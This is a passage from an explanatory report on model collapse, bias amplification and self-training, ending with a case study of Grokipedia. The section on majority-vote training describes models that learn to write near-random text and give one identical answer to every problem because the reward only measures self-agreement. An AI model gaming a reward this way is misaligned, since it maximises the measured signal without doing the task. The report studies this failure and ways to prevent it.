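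For bias, the main weakness of the proof is that it covers only random errors, which are as likely to raise a figure as to lower it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), another analysis of mixing real and synthetic text, acknowledges the same limitation. A low temperature shifts the figure in the same direction every time. Suppose the model in the nurse example samples at 0.5, and its developer keeps the original data and adds a batch of the same size each round. The share of nurses in the whole dataset rises from 67% to 73% after one batch, 78% after two and 92% after ten. The rise is much slower than under replacement, where the share passed 99% after three rounds, but the share still approaches 100% as the original photos become an ever smaller part of the dataset.

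Keeping the old data stops random errors from building up, but countering a consistent bias requires new data from outside the self-training loop. This may be why accumulation only slowed the rise in political slant when Wang, Cai and colleagues tried it on news articles.

### Why a small synthetic share can still do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: even 1% of synthetic data can cause model collapse. They also studied linear regression. With $n$ training examples, $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error is approximately

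$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ measures how much the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. If there are 100 inputs and both $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are 1, a synthetic share of 1% contributes an error of 0.0001. This makes little difference with 10,000 examples. With a million it is as large as the first term, and beyond that, more data of the same kind hardly helps.

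The two papers use the word "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that the error grows without limit over successive generations. Dohmatob and colleagues mean that the error stops falling as the dataset grows. A small, constant error therefore counts as collapse only under the second definition.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the errors in synthetic data are random and shrink in larger samples, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed mismatch between synthetic and real data. The second assumption fits social bias better, because a model that draws too small a share of women will still do so when it generates more pictures.

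But the formula also implies that a small share of biased data does little harm. It contains a square because it measures squared error, while the bias itself is proportional to the synthetic share. If women are underrepresented by 20 percentage points in 1% of the data, they are underrepresented by 0.2 points overall. Adding more data with the same mix would not remove that gap, but hardly anyone would notice it.

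In Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the error flattened out as the formula predicts. With a small language model and short stories, a moderate share of synthetic text slowed the improvement, which they expect would eventually stop. They also considered giving synthetic examples less weight, which requires knowing which examples are synthetic. In their theory, the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, so a developer with plenty of human data should discard the synthetic data.

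### How much human data is enough

Papers from 2026 estimate how much human data is needed, and their estimates depend on their assumptions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) confirms what Shumailov and colleagues proved about bell curves under replacement, but finds that the outcome changes when even 1% of the real data is kept. This is compatible with the finding about 1% synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse*, because a little human data can keep errors from growing without limit even if a little synthetic data keeps them from disappearing.

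Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, assume that developers keep all their data, add new data with a fixed synthetic share in each round, and cannot tell which examples are synthetic. They study the simple task of estimating an average. If at most half of the new data is synthetic, doubling the number of rounds halves the expected squared error, as it would with purely human data. With a larger synthetic share, the error falls more slowly. At 80%, halving it takes almost six times as many rounds.

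If all of the new data is synthetic, their formula gives the same limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. A developer who used only the first human sample would have a lower error of 1. So accumulation limits the damage from synthetic data, but the synthetic data adds nothing useful in this setting.

Their second task, classification, more closely resembles how a model can treat a small group badly. Suppose that a rare kind of case is missing from the first human sample, and the first model labels it wrongly. When such cases appear later, people label some of them correctly, but the model mislabels the rest in the same way. Ordinary training teaches the next model the majority label. If the model provides more than half of the labels, the correct ones may never catch up. When it provides 80% of them, there is a 60% chance that this happens and the model repeats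 its mistake forever, even though new human labels arrive in every round.

Amin and colleagues also show that a different training method can avoid this with any proportion of synthetic data below 100%. The developer keeps the previous model and compares its answers with the new labels. Any label that differs from the model's answer must have come from a person, so it is evidence that the model made a mistake. The method requires the developer to know the proportion of synthetic data, and its guarantee doesn't account for how much computation is needed, so it proves that the problem can be solved but is not yet a practical tool.

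#### Human data against a low temperature

Marchi and colleagues include temperature in their analysis, which makes it more useful for questions of bias. In their model, the developer accumulates data and adds $\mu$ new human examples for every synthetic one. Let $\theta_0$ be the human distribution and $\tau(\theta)$ the output of a model that has learned the distribution $\theta$. If training is accurate, the loop can settle only where

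$$\theta=\frac{\tau(\theta)+\mu\,\theta_0}{1+\mu}$$

This is an average of the model's output and the human data. For the nurse example, with the model sampling at 0.5 and a starting share of 67%, the equation gives these results:

| Human examples per synthetic example | Final share of nurses in the data |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 to 4 | 93% |
| 1 to 1 | 81% |
| 9 to 1 | 68% |

New human data stops the share from reaching 100%, but keeping it near 67% takes a lot of that data. Raising the temperature to 1 would keep the share there without any human data, apart from random errors. In the one-to-one case, the model's own output is more lopsided than the data, at about 95% nurses.

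Marchi and colleagues derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees the loop stays near such a point. They conclude that loops need more human data than earlier work implied. The ratio rises steeply if some outcomes are rare. For an outcome with a share of 1%, it exceeds 20,000 human examples per synthetic one, even at a temperature of 1.

No developer could meet that requirement, but it is sufficient and probably far more than necessary. At a temperature of 1 and with accurate training, their equation leads back to the human distribution given any amount of new human data.

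#### Image generators and small groups

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, the kind behind most image generators. They assume that each model learns from a mixture of fresh human data and the latest model's output, and that it makes only small errors. If $\alpha$ is the share of fresh data, the contribution of an error from $m$ rounds ago shrinks by a factor of

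$$(1-\alpha)^{2m}$$

About 12% of the effect is left after ten rounds with 10% fresh data, and less than 2% is left after three rounds with 50%. When the loop ran for 20 generations on artificial data with several clusters, the clusters dispersed with 10% fresh data, spread out but remained recognisable with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that repeatedly training diffusion models on generated data causes drift even if each model learns perfectly. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Developers stop slightly before the end because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves a little noise in every picture. When these pictures become training data, the noise accumulates. If half of the training data in each round is fresh, the output settles into a mixture in which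 half of the data has noise from one round, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and so on.

The blur has little effect on averages but a much larger effect on fine structure, such as separate peaks and rare values. A small, distinctive group could therefore merge with its neighbours while the overall averages still look right. Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping a little later in each generation, which in theory prevents the blur from accumulating.

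Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found something similar in pictures of clothing. They trained image generators on fixed amounts of real pictures and the previous model's output, and added noise to some of the output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its proper level. The noise made pictures of other items look enough like bags for the classifier to label them as bags, and made actual bags harder to recognise.

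Many measures of bias count how often a group appears. If people were affected in the same way as bags, such a count could stay the same while the model became worse at depicting the group.

#### Several models at once

On the web, models also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* as a network, where an arrow from one model to another means the second learns from the first. They assume all the models are meant to learn the same distribution. A stable source is either natural data or a model that no longer changes.

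They found that a model's error stays under control if everything it learns from can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a stable source. Having such a source itself isn't enough. In one example, a model learns from a stable source and also from a second model that trains only on its own output. Both collapse, because the second model's errors grow without limit and keep reaching the first. So a developer who is careful with human data could still have a problem if much of the web came from a model whose developer wasn't.

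### What human data pulls the model towards

These results all measure error as distance from the human data. In the nurse example, 67% counts as correct only because it is the share in the original labels. If people had labelled many of the doctors as nurses, a perfectly faithful model with plenty of fresh human data would keep repeating the mistake with a faithfulness error of zero. Human data can limit the bias that a loop adds, but it cannot remove the bias of the people who produced it.

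Human data in the mix can even keep a bias in place that would otherwise have faded. The model that writes stories about doctors, for example, drifts to making 60% of them men when it learns only from model-written stories. If people write half of the stories in every round, and 90% of their doctors are men, the share settles at 80% instead. If the human stories were balanced, the share would settle at 53% rather than rising to 60%. New human data raises or lowers the bias depending on whether it is more or less biased than the model.

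Amin and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It treats every label that contradicts the model as a correction, which is reasonable if people are always right, as the paper's proof assumes. If people are wrong about some group and the model is right by chance, the model will learn their error.

### When the human data is a skewed selection

Developers train only on the writing and photographs that they can obtain and that pass their filters, and this selection can be skewed in ways that human data as a whole is not. Marchi and colleagues define "human data" in a footnote as data from any fixed outside distribution, so their theory works just as well if that distribution is a poor sample of humanity.

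Suppose nurses are 67% of the women in all available photos but 80% in the photos a developer keeps, perhaps because many of those come from hospital recruitment pages. If the models copy their data faithfully, the loop will settle at 80%, and adding more photos from the same pages will only hold it there more firmly. The model shows no bias amplification relative to the retained photos, but its figure is 13 points above the share in all available photos.

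Chance can also skew a sample, particularly for small groups. A developer who reuses the same human sample in every round preserves that error. In the calculation by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, about 60% of the final error under accumulation comes from the first human sample. New random samples would average these errors out, which is a good reason to prefer fresh human data. But they would not correct the skew of the recruitment pages, because each new sample would have it too.

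A developer who wants to be sure that text is human might prefer text from before the release of ChatGPT, when the web had far less model-written text, but older text can be out of date. Taori and Hashimoto's limit assumes that what people produce doesn't change over time, which they list as one of its main weaknesses. If more women become surgeons, a training loop that relies on a 2021 archive will keep pulling the model back to 2021 proportions.

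To correct a skewed selection, a developer needs to know how it differs from the population the model is supposed to represent. This information could come from official statistics on the share of women among surgeons, or from a record of which users have left a service. More examples from the same source do not provide this information, whether people or models produced them.

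## Whether a model can judge its own training data

A developer without outside information could ask the model itself to separate good training data from bad. This may work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, solving an equation can take many steps, but substituting the solution back in to check it takes one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. The model can also answer the same question many times. If its mistakes vary and its correct answers agree, the most common answer is probably right.

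### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives $N$ independent responses, where $N$ is odd and each response is correct with probability $p$. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is correct as

$$\sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

A majority vote over 11 responses raises an accuracy of 0.6 to about 0.75 but lowers an accuracy of 0.4 to about 0.25. With 101 responses, the accuracies become about 0.98 and 0.02. Voting therefore makes occasional errors rarer and errors that most responses share more common. If 60% of a model's responses repeat the myth about cracking knuckles, about 75% of its 11-response votes will repeat it too.

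The responses are independent only in that the model samples each one separately. They all come from what the same model has learned, so sampling more of them gives a better estimate of what the model usually says but adds no new information about knuckles.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. A model that is right 80% of the time on half of its questions and 40% on the other half averages 60%. Voting with 11 responses raises the average only to 62%, because accuracy rises to 99% on the first half but falls to 25% on the second.

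### Chess models that outplayed their sources

The people who supply training data also make different mistakes from one another, and a model can average these out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules or the players' ratings.

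At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their data. They could not do this at a temperature of 1, where a perfect imitator plays like a randomly chosen player from its data and so cannot, on average, play better than the best of them. Near zero, it always plays the most common move, which amounts to a vote among the players. If one player would blunder in a position and most others would not, the imitator avoids the blunder. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

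A model can surpass the players it learns from only if their mistakes differ. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000 involves more than random errors. Consistent with this explanation, the moves played in common positions became less varied as the rating limit on the data rose.

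A low temperature removes blunders here the same way it removed the doctors from the nurse example. This helps in chess because the most common move is usually better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues stress that their models only filtered out errors and did not produce ideas beyond their sources. The models never trained on their own games. If they had, the gain would probably not have repeated, because the low temperature would have left little variety for the next model to average out.

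### Training on the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote as a training signal. For each mathematics problem, the method samples 64 answers from the model and treats the most common one as correct. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give matching answers. The model trains on the test problems but never sees their solutions.

The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math improved its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500 problems. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Five other models gained between 1 and 5 points on GPQA.

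Some of the gain in mathematics may have come from learning to finish answers within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model scored only 25.9% before training, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% and its responses averaged 624 tokens.

The method worked even when most of the votes were wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the winning answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 3, and out of 100 responses, 17 give 7, five give 3, and the rest give various other numbers. The vote picks 7, so the method rewards 17 wrong responses and fails to reward the five correct ones. But it correctly withholds the reward from the other 78, which are also wrong.

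Lucky hits, where a wrong vote still gives a response the right reward, need a wide range of wrong answers. If the only options are "he" and "she", or "attorney" and "paralegal", a wrong vote gives every response the wrong reward. Many measures of social bias use two-option questions.

#### How the gains turn into failures

Shafayat and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on larger sets of problems and tested it on others. On two of the three training sets, its best score was about the same as with training on the true answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest, it got about three quarters of the way to the score from true answers. Accuracy with DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose suddenly.

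The model wrote almost random text and then gave the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because the reward measures only whether the model's answers agree with each other.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training at the right time, which they could identify using true answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems. Another was to take all the votes from the original model in advance, so that the model in training could not influence its own labels. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also helped, even when they judged difficulty by the size of the majority. Of these methods, only early stopping clearly depends on outside information.

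Later work found the same weakness in other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model it tested failed under prolonged training, except one specialised in mathematics. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed on mathematics in this way scored about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, so tests in those areas can miss the damage. The collapse mostly affected the final answer and left the reasoning before it largely intact.

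*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single question, this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's favourite answer to 1, whether or not the answer is correct. *MS-TTRL* (2026) also points out that most of these methods rely on how often an answer occurs, which is a problem when a question has several good answers. For example, a story can reasonably have a male or a female doctor, but if 60% of the model's stories have a man, a vote rewards only those stories.

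### Errors that cancel across questions

Zuo and colleagues trained models using a signal that began with the models' own majority votes. After training, single responses were more accurate than the original models' majority votes. Such a large improvement is hard to explain if voting only reinforces a model's favourite answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at many questions together. Training adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. A wrong label does lasting harm only if other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction. If $B$ wrong labels each push with strength $s$, and $\rho$ is how well the pushes align on average, the total push is

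$$s\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

The combined strength of 256 wrong labels is 16 times that of one if their directions are unrelated, and 256 times if they are identical. Even an average alignment of 0.045 makes it 57 times. The true signal is also aligned across questions, so in a large batch it outweighs unrelated errors but not shared ones.

One test of whether a model can judge its own training data compared the direction of training under different labels with the direction under true answers. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative score means training moves away from the true answers. Scores slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

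| Source of the reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, some flipped by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, more flipped by the same rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The shared rule reversed the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. This ruined the training, whereas reversing the same number of rewards at random did almost no harm.

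In a short training run, the model also corrected some of its own wrong majority answers. Of 134 hard problems outside the training data, 66 started with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 steps, about three times as many as drawing new samples without training would produce. Training on true answers helped more, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on majority answers.

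These results refine the arithmetic of voting, because an error shared by most responses to one question can disappear if the model handles related questions correctly. Stereotypes are much harder to remove, because a model that assumes surgeons are men will tend to do so in every question about surgeons. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail on widely held misconceptions for this reason, but they tested only mathematics. They also note that Qwen models, on which much of this research relies, can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

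A model can't easily find errors that its responses share by itself. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the error in a vote into chance error, which comes from sampling only a few responses, and bias, which would remain even with unlimited responses. They conclude that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method deals only with chance error.

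### Models that prefer their own text

An essay or a news summary has no final answer to count, so developers often have a model rate the whole text. Model judges tend to favour their own writing. Earlier research linked this to predictability, since judges favour text they can easily predict, and a model's own text is the easiest for it to predict.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured this preference in two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of summaries of 100 news articles, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on answers to general questions and repeated the test. Each set of answers came from people, a single Llama model, or several different models. The scores below are differences in average preference, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. Ranges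 cover sets of answers from smaller and larger models.

| Fine-tuning data | Own text over other text, 8B | Same, 70B | Model text over human text, 8B | Same, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.598 to 0.613 |
| Several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.488 to 0.613 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 | −0.013 | 0.498 |

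All the fine-tuning reduced the models' preference for their own text, and human data reduced it most. Their preference for model-written text in general was larger and, in the 70B model, much more persistent. A different model used as the judge would therefore still not treat human and model-written text equally.

After training on human answers, the 8B model chose the summaries from every source about half the time. Its near-zero scores may therefore mean that it became impartial, or that it lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. The scores also don't distinguish a preference for familiar text from a correct judgement that some summaries were better.

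If predictability drives the preference, a model that selects its own training data would favour text that matches its habitual assumptions as well as its style. Between two equally good stories, it might pick the one with a male surgeon because that was more predictable to it. Schaffelder and Gatt did not test for this.

### How good an outside verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that a model can be much better at producing good answers than at recognising them. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers a program can check. The model's first answer was within 1% of the correct one in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases. But when the model selected the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability, its accuracy was only 19.2%.

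An outside verifier could find those better answers, and it can make many mistakes and still be useful. Let $p$ be the share of wrong labels in the generated data, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. For classification into two classes, with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if $p$ is below

$$p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

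If a share $p$ of the original labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the correct labels and a fraction $\psi$ of the wrong ones, then the correct labels it keeps are a share $(1-p)\phi$ of the original data and the wrong ones a share $p\psi$. The new model learns whichever is larger, so it becomes perfectly accurate when $p$ is below $\phi/(\phi+\psi)$ and learns the exact opposite of the truth when $p$ is above it.

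A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones can turn a mostly wrong dataset into a mostly correct one. If 600 out of 1,000 labels are wrong, it keeps 360 correct labels and 180 wrong ones. With this verifier, the kept labels are mostly correct as long as fewer than 75% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 50% without a verifier.

The result depends on how many of this particular generator's mistakes the verifier catches. Suppose the verifier learned the same myths from similar text, so it keeps 90% of the generator's wrong labels as well as 90% of the correct ones. The threshold then returns to one half, and the selected data contains 540 wrong labels and 360 correct ones. The verifier may still be excellent at catching other models' mistakes.

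Real tasks don't have such a sharp threshold, but the formula was a good guide in the eigenvalue experiment. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers was worse than the model that generated them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy almost doubled. The new model matched the old one at a $p_*$ of around 0.65, corresponding to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones.

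A different, stronger model is not necessarily a good verifier. In another experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama-2 or a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected some of them for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, yet its selection was no more useful than a random one. Llama-2's own selection produced a better model than the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose examples that were easy to learn from, and that the selection included news articles it had not trained on. Because those articles brought in new information, the result does not clearly show a model improving itself.

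#### Poor labels with a reliable check

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ask how much outside help a training loop needs to keep improving. In each round, the model answers every question several times, and a check keeps a correct answer if there is one. An outside source supplies answers to the questions the model got wrong every time. Most of these answers may be wrong, and nobody checks them before training. The next model trains on all the data so far.

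They prove that the model will eventually answer nearly every question correctly if at least a fixed share $\beta$ of the outside answers is right in each round. A correct outside answer gives the model some chance of producing that answer itself. Once the model does, the answer passes the check and is added to the training data again and again, until it outweighs the earlier wrong answers.

For an error rate of 5% and a total weight of 0.05 on each round's outside answers, the formula guarantees success within 58 rounds if only a tenth of those answers are right, and within 13 rounds if half are right. The proof assumes that the model can learn its training data perfectly.

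The loop can tolerate such poor answers only because the proof also assumes that the check never makes a mistake. In the experiments, the check compared answers to school mathematics problems with known solutions. The small model Gemma 2 2B started at 21.9% accuracy on new problems. These were the results after five rounds:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of the model's own answers | 15.3% |
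| Only its correct answers | 37.1% |
| Its correct answers and outside answers | 44.6% |

One round of training on human-written solutions gave 36.9%. The "outside" answers came from another copy of the original Gemma model, which made more attempts at the problems the first copy had failed. The known solutions determined which of these attempts went into the data, so the loop's outside input was mainly the problems and their solutions. On programming tasks, training only on correct answers also beat training on all answers, but adding the outside answers made no clear difference on new tasks.

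Social bias is difficult to check for perfectly because it may appear only in the proportions across thousands of stories, and not in any one story about a surgeon.

### How selection installs a preference

When no perfect check is available, the selector's preferences enter the data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under idealised conditions, a model trained repeatedly on selected outputs moves towards whatever the selector prefers.

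The doctor stories show how quickly a small preference can take over. Suppose a selector keeps 60% of the stories about male doctors and 50% of those about female doctors, and each model copies the proportions of the selected stories exactly. If $x_t$ is the share of male doctors after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{t}\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}$$

From an even split, the share of stories about men reaches 86% after ten generations and 97% after twenty. The first model had no bias and no model exaggerated the proportions in its training data, so all of the bias came from the selector. If the first model had written about men in 30% of its stories, the share would still have passed 50% within five generations.

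A selector with the opposite preference would reduce an existing bias in favour of men just as quickly, and then continue past an even split. To stop at an even split, it would need to measure the current proportions and adjust its choices as they change. It also can't select text the model never writes.

Fresh human data limits the effect. If half of each generation's stories come from people and are evenly balanced between men and women, the same selector raises the share of men in the training data only to about 54%.

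### Code tests, human raters and a second model

A code test, such as the Python checks in *Absolute Zero*, is the verifier least likely to make the same errors as a language model. It checks whether the program produces the required result, regardless of how plausible the code looks. But a test catches only the errors its writer thought to check for. A program that ranks job applicants could pass every test of its calculations and still give women lower scores. For that error, $\psi$ is as high as $\phi$, and the test is no better than having no verifier.

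People can notice that the program treats women unfairly without first writing a test for it. They also know things the training text leaves out. However, the model learned many of its errors from people, so a rater who believes the knuckle myth will approve of it too. Taking a vote among several raters reduces careless mistakes, as it does for models, but strengthens any prejudice most of them share. Recruiting raters with different views can make their errors less alike, but the raters may then disagree about what counts as bias.

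A second model is cheaper than human raters, but its mistakes are probably the most similar to the generator's. Even a model from another company may have learned from much the same web pages, and changing the judge's model family made almost no difference in Guo and colleagues' chains. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward model, which is trained to score responses. Its errors were far more aligned across questions than those of majority votes, although on mathematics it still agreed closely with the true answers, at 0.982.

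A second model is more useful if it has information that the generator lacks, such as official employment figures or the group that each example describes. The benefit then comes mostly from that information. Developers can also test any verifier before they rely on it, by calculating $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each kind of error on a sample of the generator's output with trustworthy labels. Someone outside the loop has to provide those labels, but this test requires far fewer of them than checking the whole dataset would.

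## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia rewritten by a language model

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, uses its language model Grok to both write and verify text. In June 2025, Musk announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected version. His reason, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He also asked users of his social network X to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

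Silver and Sutton also want models to get past human errors, but they rely on outcomes in the world to correct those errors. Musk's plan relies on Grok itself to identify errors, although much of the model's training came from the text it is supposed to correct. Prospect points out that Grok, like virtually all large language models, depends heavily on Wikipedia for training data.

### How Grok writes the articles

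Musk explained in September 2025 that Grok takes a page, such as a Wikipedia article, and identifies what is true, partly true, false or missing. It then removes the falsehoods, corrects the half-truths and adds the missing context. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* reports that he presented this as a way to clean up Grok's training data.

The following month, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia for human readers. It opened with 885,279 articles, compared with more than 7 million in the English Wikipedia, according to *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025). Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

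xAI has not published the details of how Grok writes Grokipedia's articles. *LLMpedia* (2026), which compares Grokipedia with an encyclopedia that a language model wrote from memory, found signs that Grok looks things up as it writes. One article still contained part of its exchange with its retrieval tools, and others merged several people into one. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes finding an article that credited him with another Bill Adair's 19 years in minor league baseball. He counted 32 errors in the article that was really about him, only seven of which looked invented.

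Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides which to accept. By February 2026, it was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026. From about 24 April, the articles they checked stopped changing. Updates resumed in late September.

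### Whether xAI has trained Grok on Grokipedia

If xAI trained a Grok model on Grokipedia, the articles would be self-generated data and Musk's loop would be complete. The company's public documents don't show whether it has done so. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (xAI, July 2026) lists web pages that xAI's crawler collected between January 2024 and June 2026, as well as synthetic data from the company's own models. Grokipedia was online for the last eight months of that period, so the crawler could have collected it, but the summary describes websites only by category.

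SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), an updated version from August under the company's new name, adds that Grok 4.3 produced some of the synthetic data. It lists reasoning, coding and safety among the uses of such data, but doesn't mention rewritten reference works.

Before that, xAI disclosed even less. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored it zero for disclosing how it acquires data. In December 2025, xAI sued to overturn a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

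Grokipedia is therefore evidence about what happens when a model rewrites human text once, not about recursive training. However, Grokipedia also cites some of Grok's earlier output. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations between users and the Grok chatbot. One of these conversations is cited for a claim in the first section of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user had begun it by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok had described the results as partly speculative.

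Other companies' models use Grokipedia too. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million to Wikipedia.

### How much of Wikipedia remains

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 articles, nearly all of the first version (0.1), in the three days after the launch. They divided each article and its Wikipedia counterpart into short passages and compared the embeddings. In 56% of the articles, a notice stated that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia under its licence. These had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, and the others 0.77. (A similarity of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the words are the same, and a single loaded word may hardly change the score.)

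Some passages were identical, including their mistakes. Wikipedia's article on an Indian power station contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and so did Grokipedia's.

Grok changed contested subjects the most. Among 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% had no licence notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that Grok worked from different instructions for the two groups.

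Websites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's. Those they consider generally unreliable made up 5.4%, compared with 2.9%. This standard suits Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise. But Grokipedia also had a smaller share of high-quality citations under a separate set of ratings based on several expert sources.

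Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a later study that compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with Grokipedia's versions. Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of the articles. Irish Tech News reports that both encyclopedias drew on left-leaning news sources overall, but Grokipedia's sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's on religion, history, literature and art.

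### Audits of political slant

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo et al., 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on newspaper articles scored every sentence on a political scale from left to right. Both encyclopedias leaned left on most topics, but Grokipedia was further right than Wikipedia on all six.

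Six pairs of articles is a very small sample, and the classifier seems to react to subject matter as well as slant. One sentence it labeled left-leaning described the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting and the calls for action that followed. Eibl and colleagues collected the pages in November and December 2025. Later researchers class the Eibl study as covering version 0.1, although version 0.2 was already out in November.

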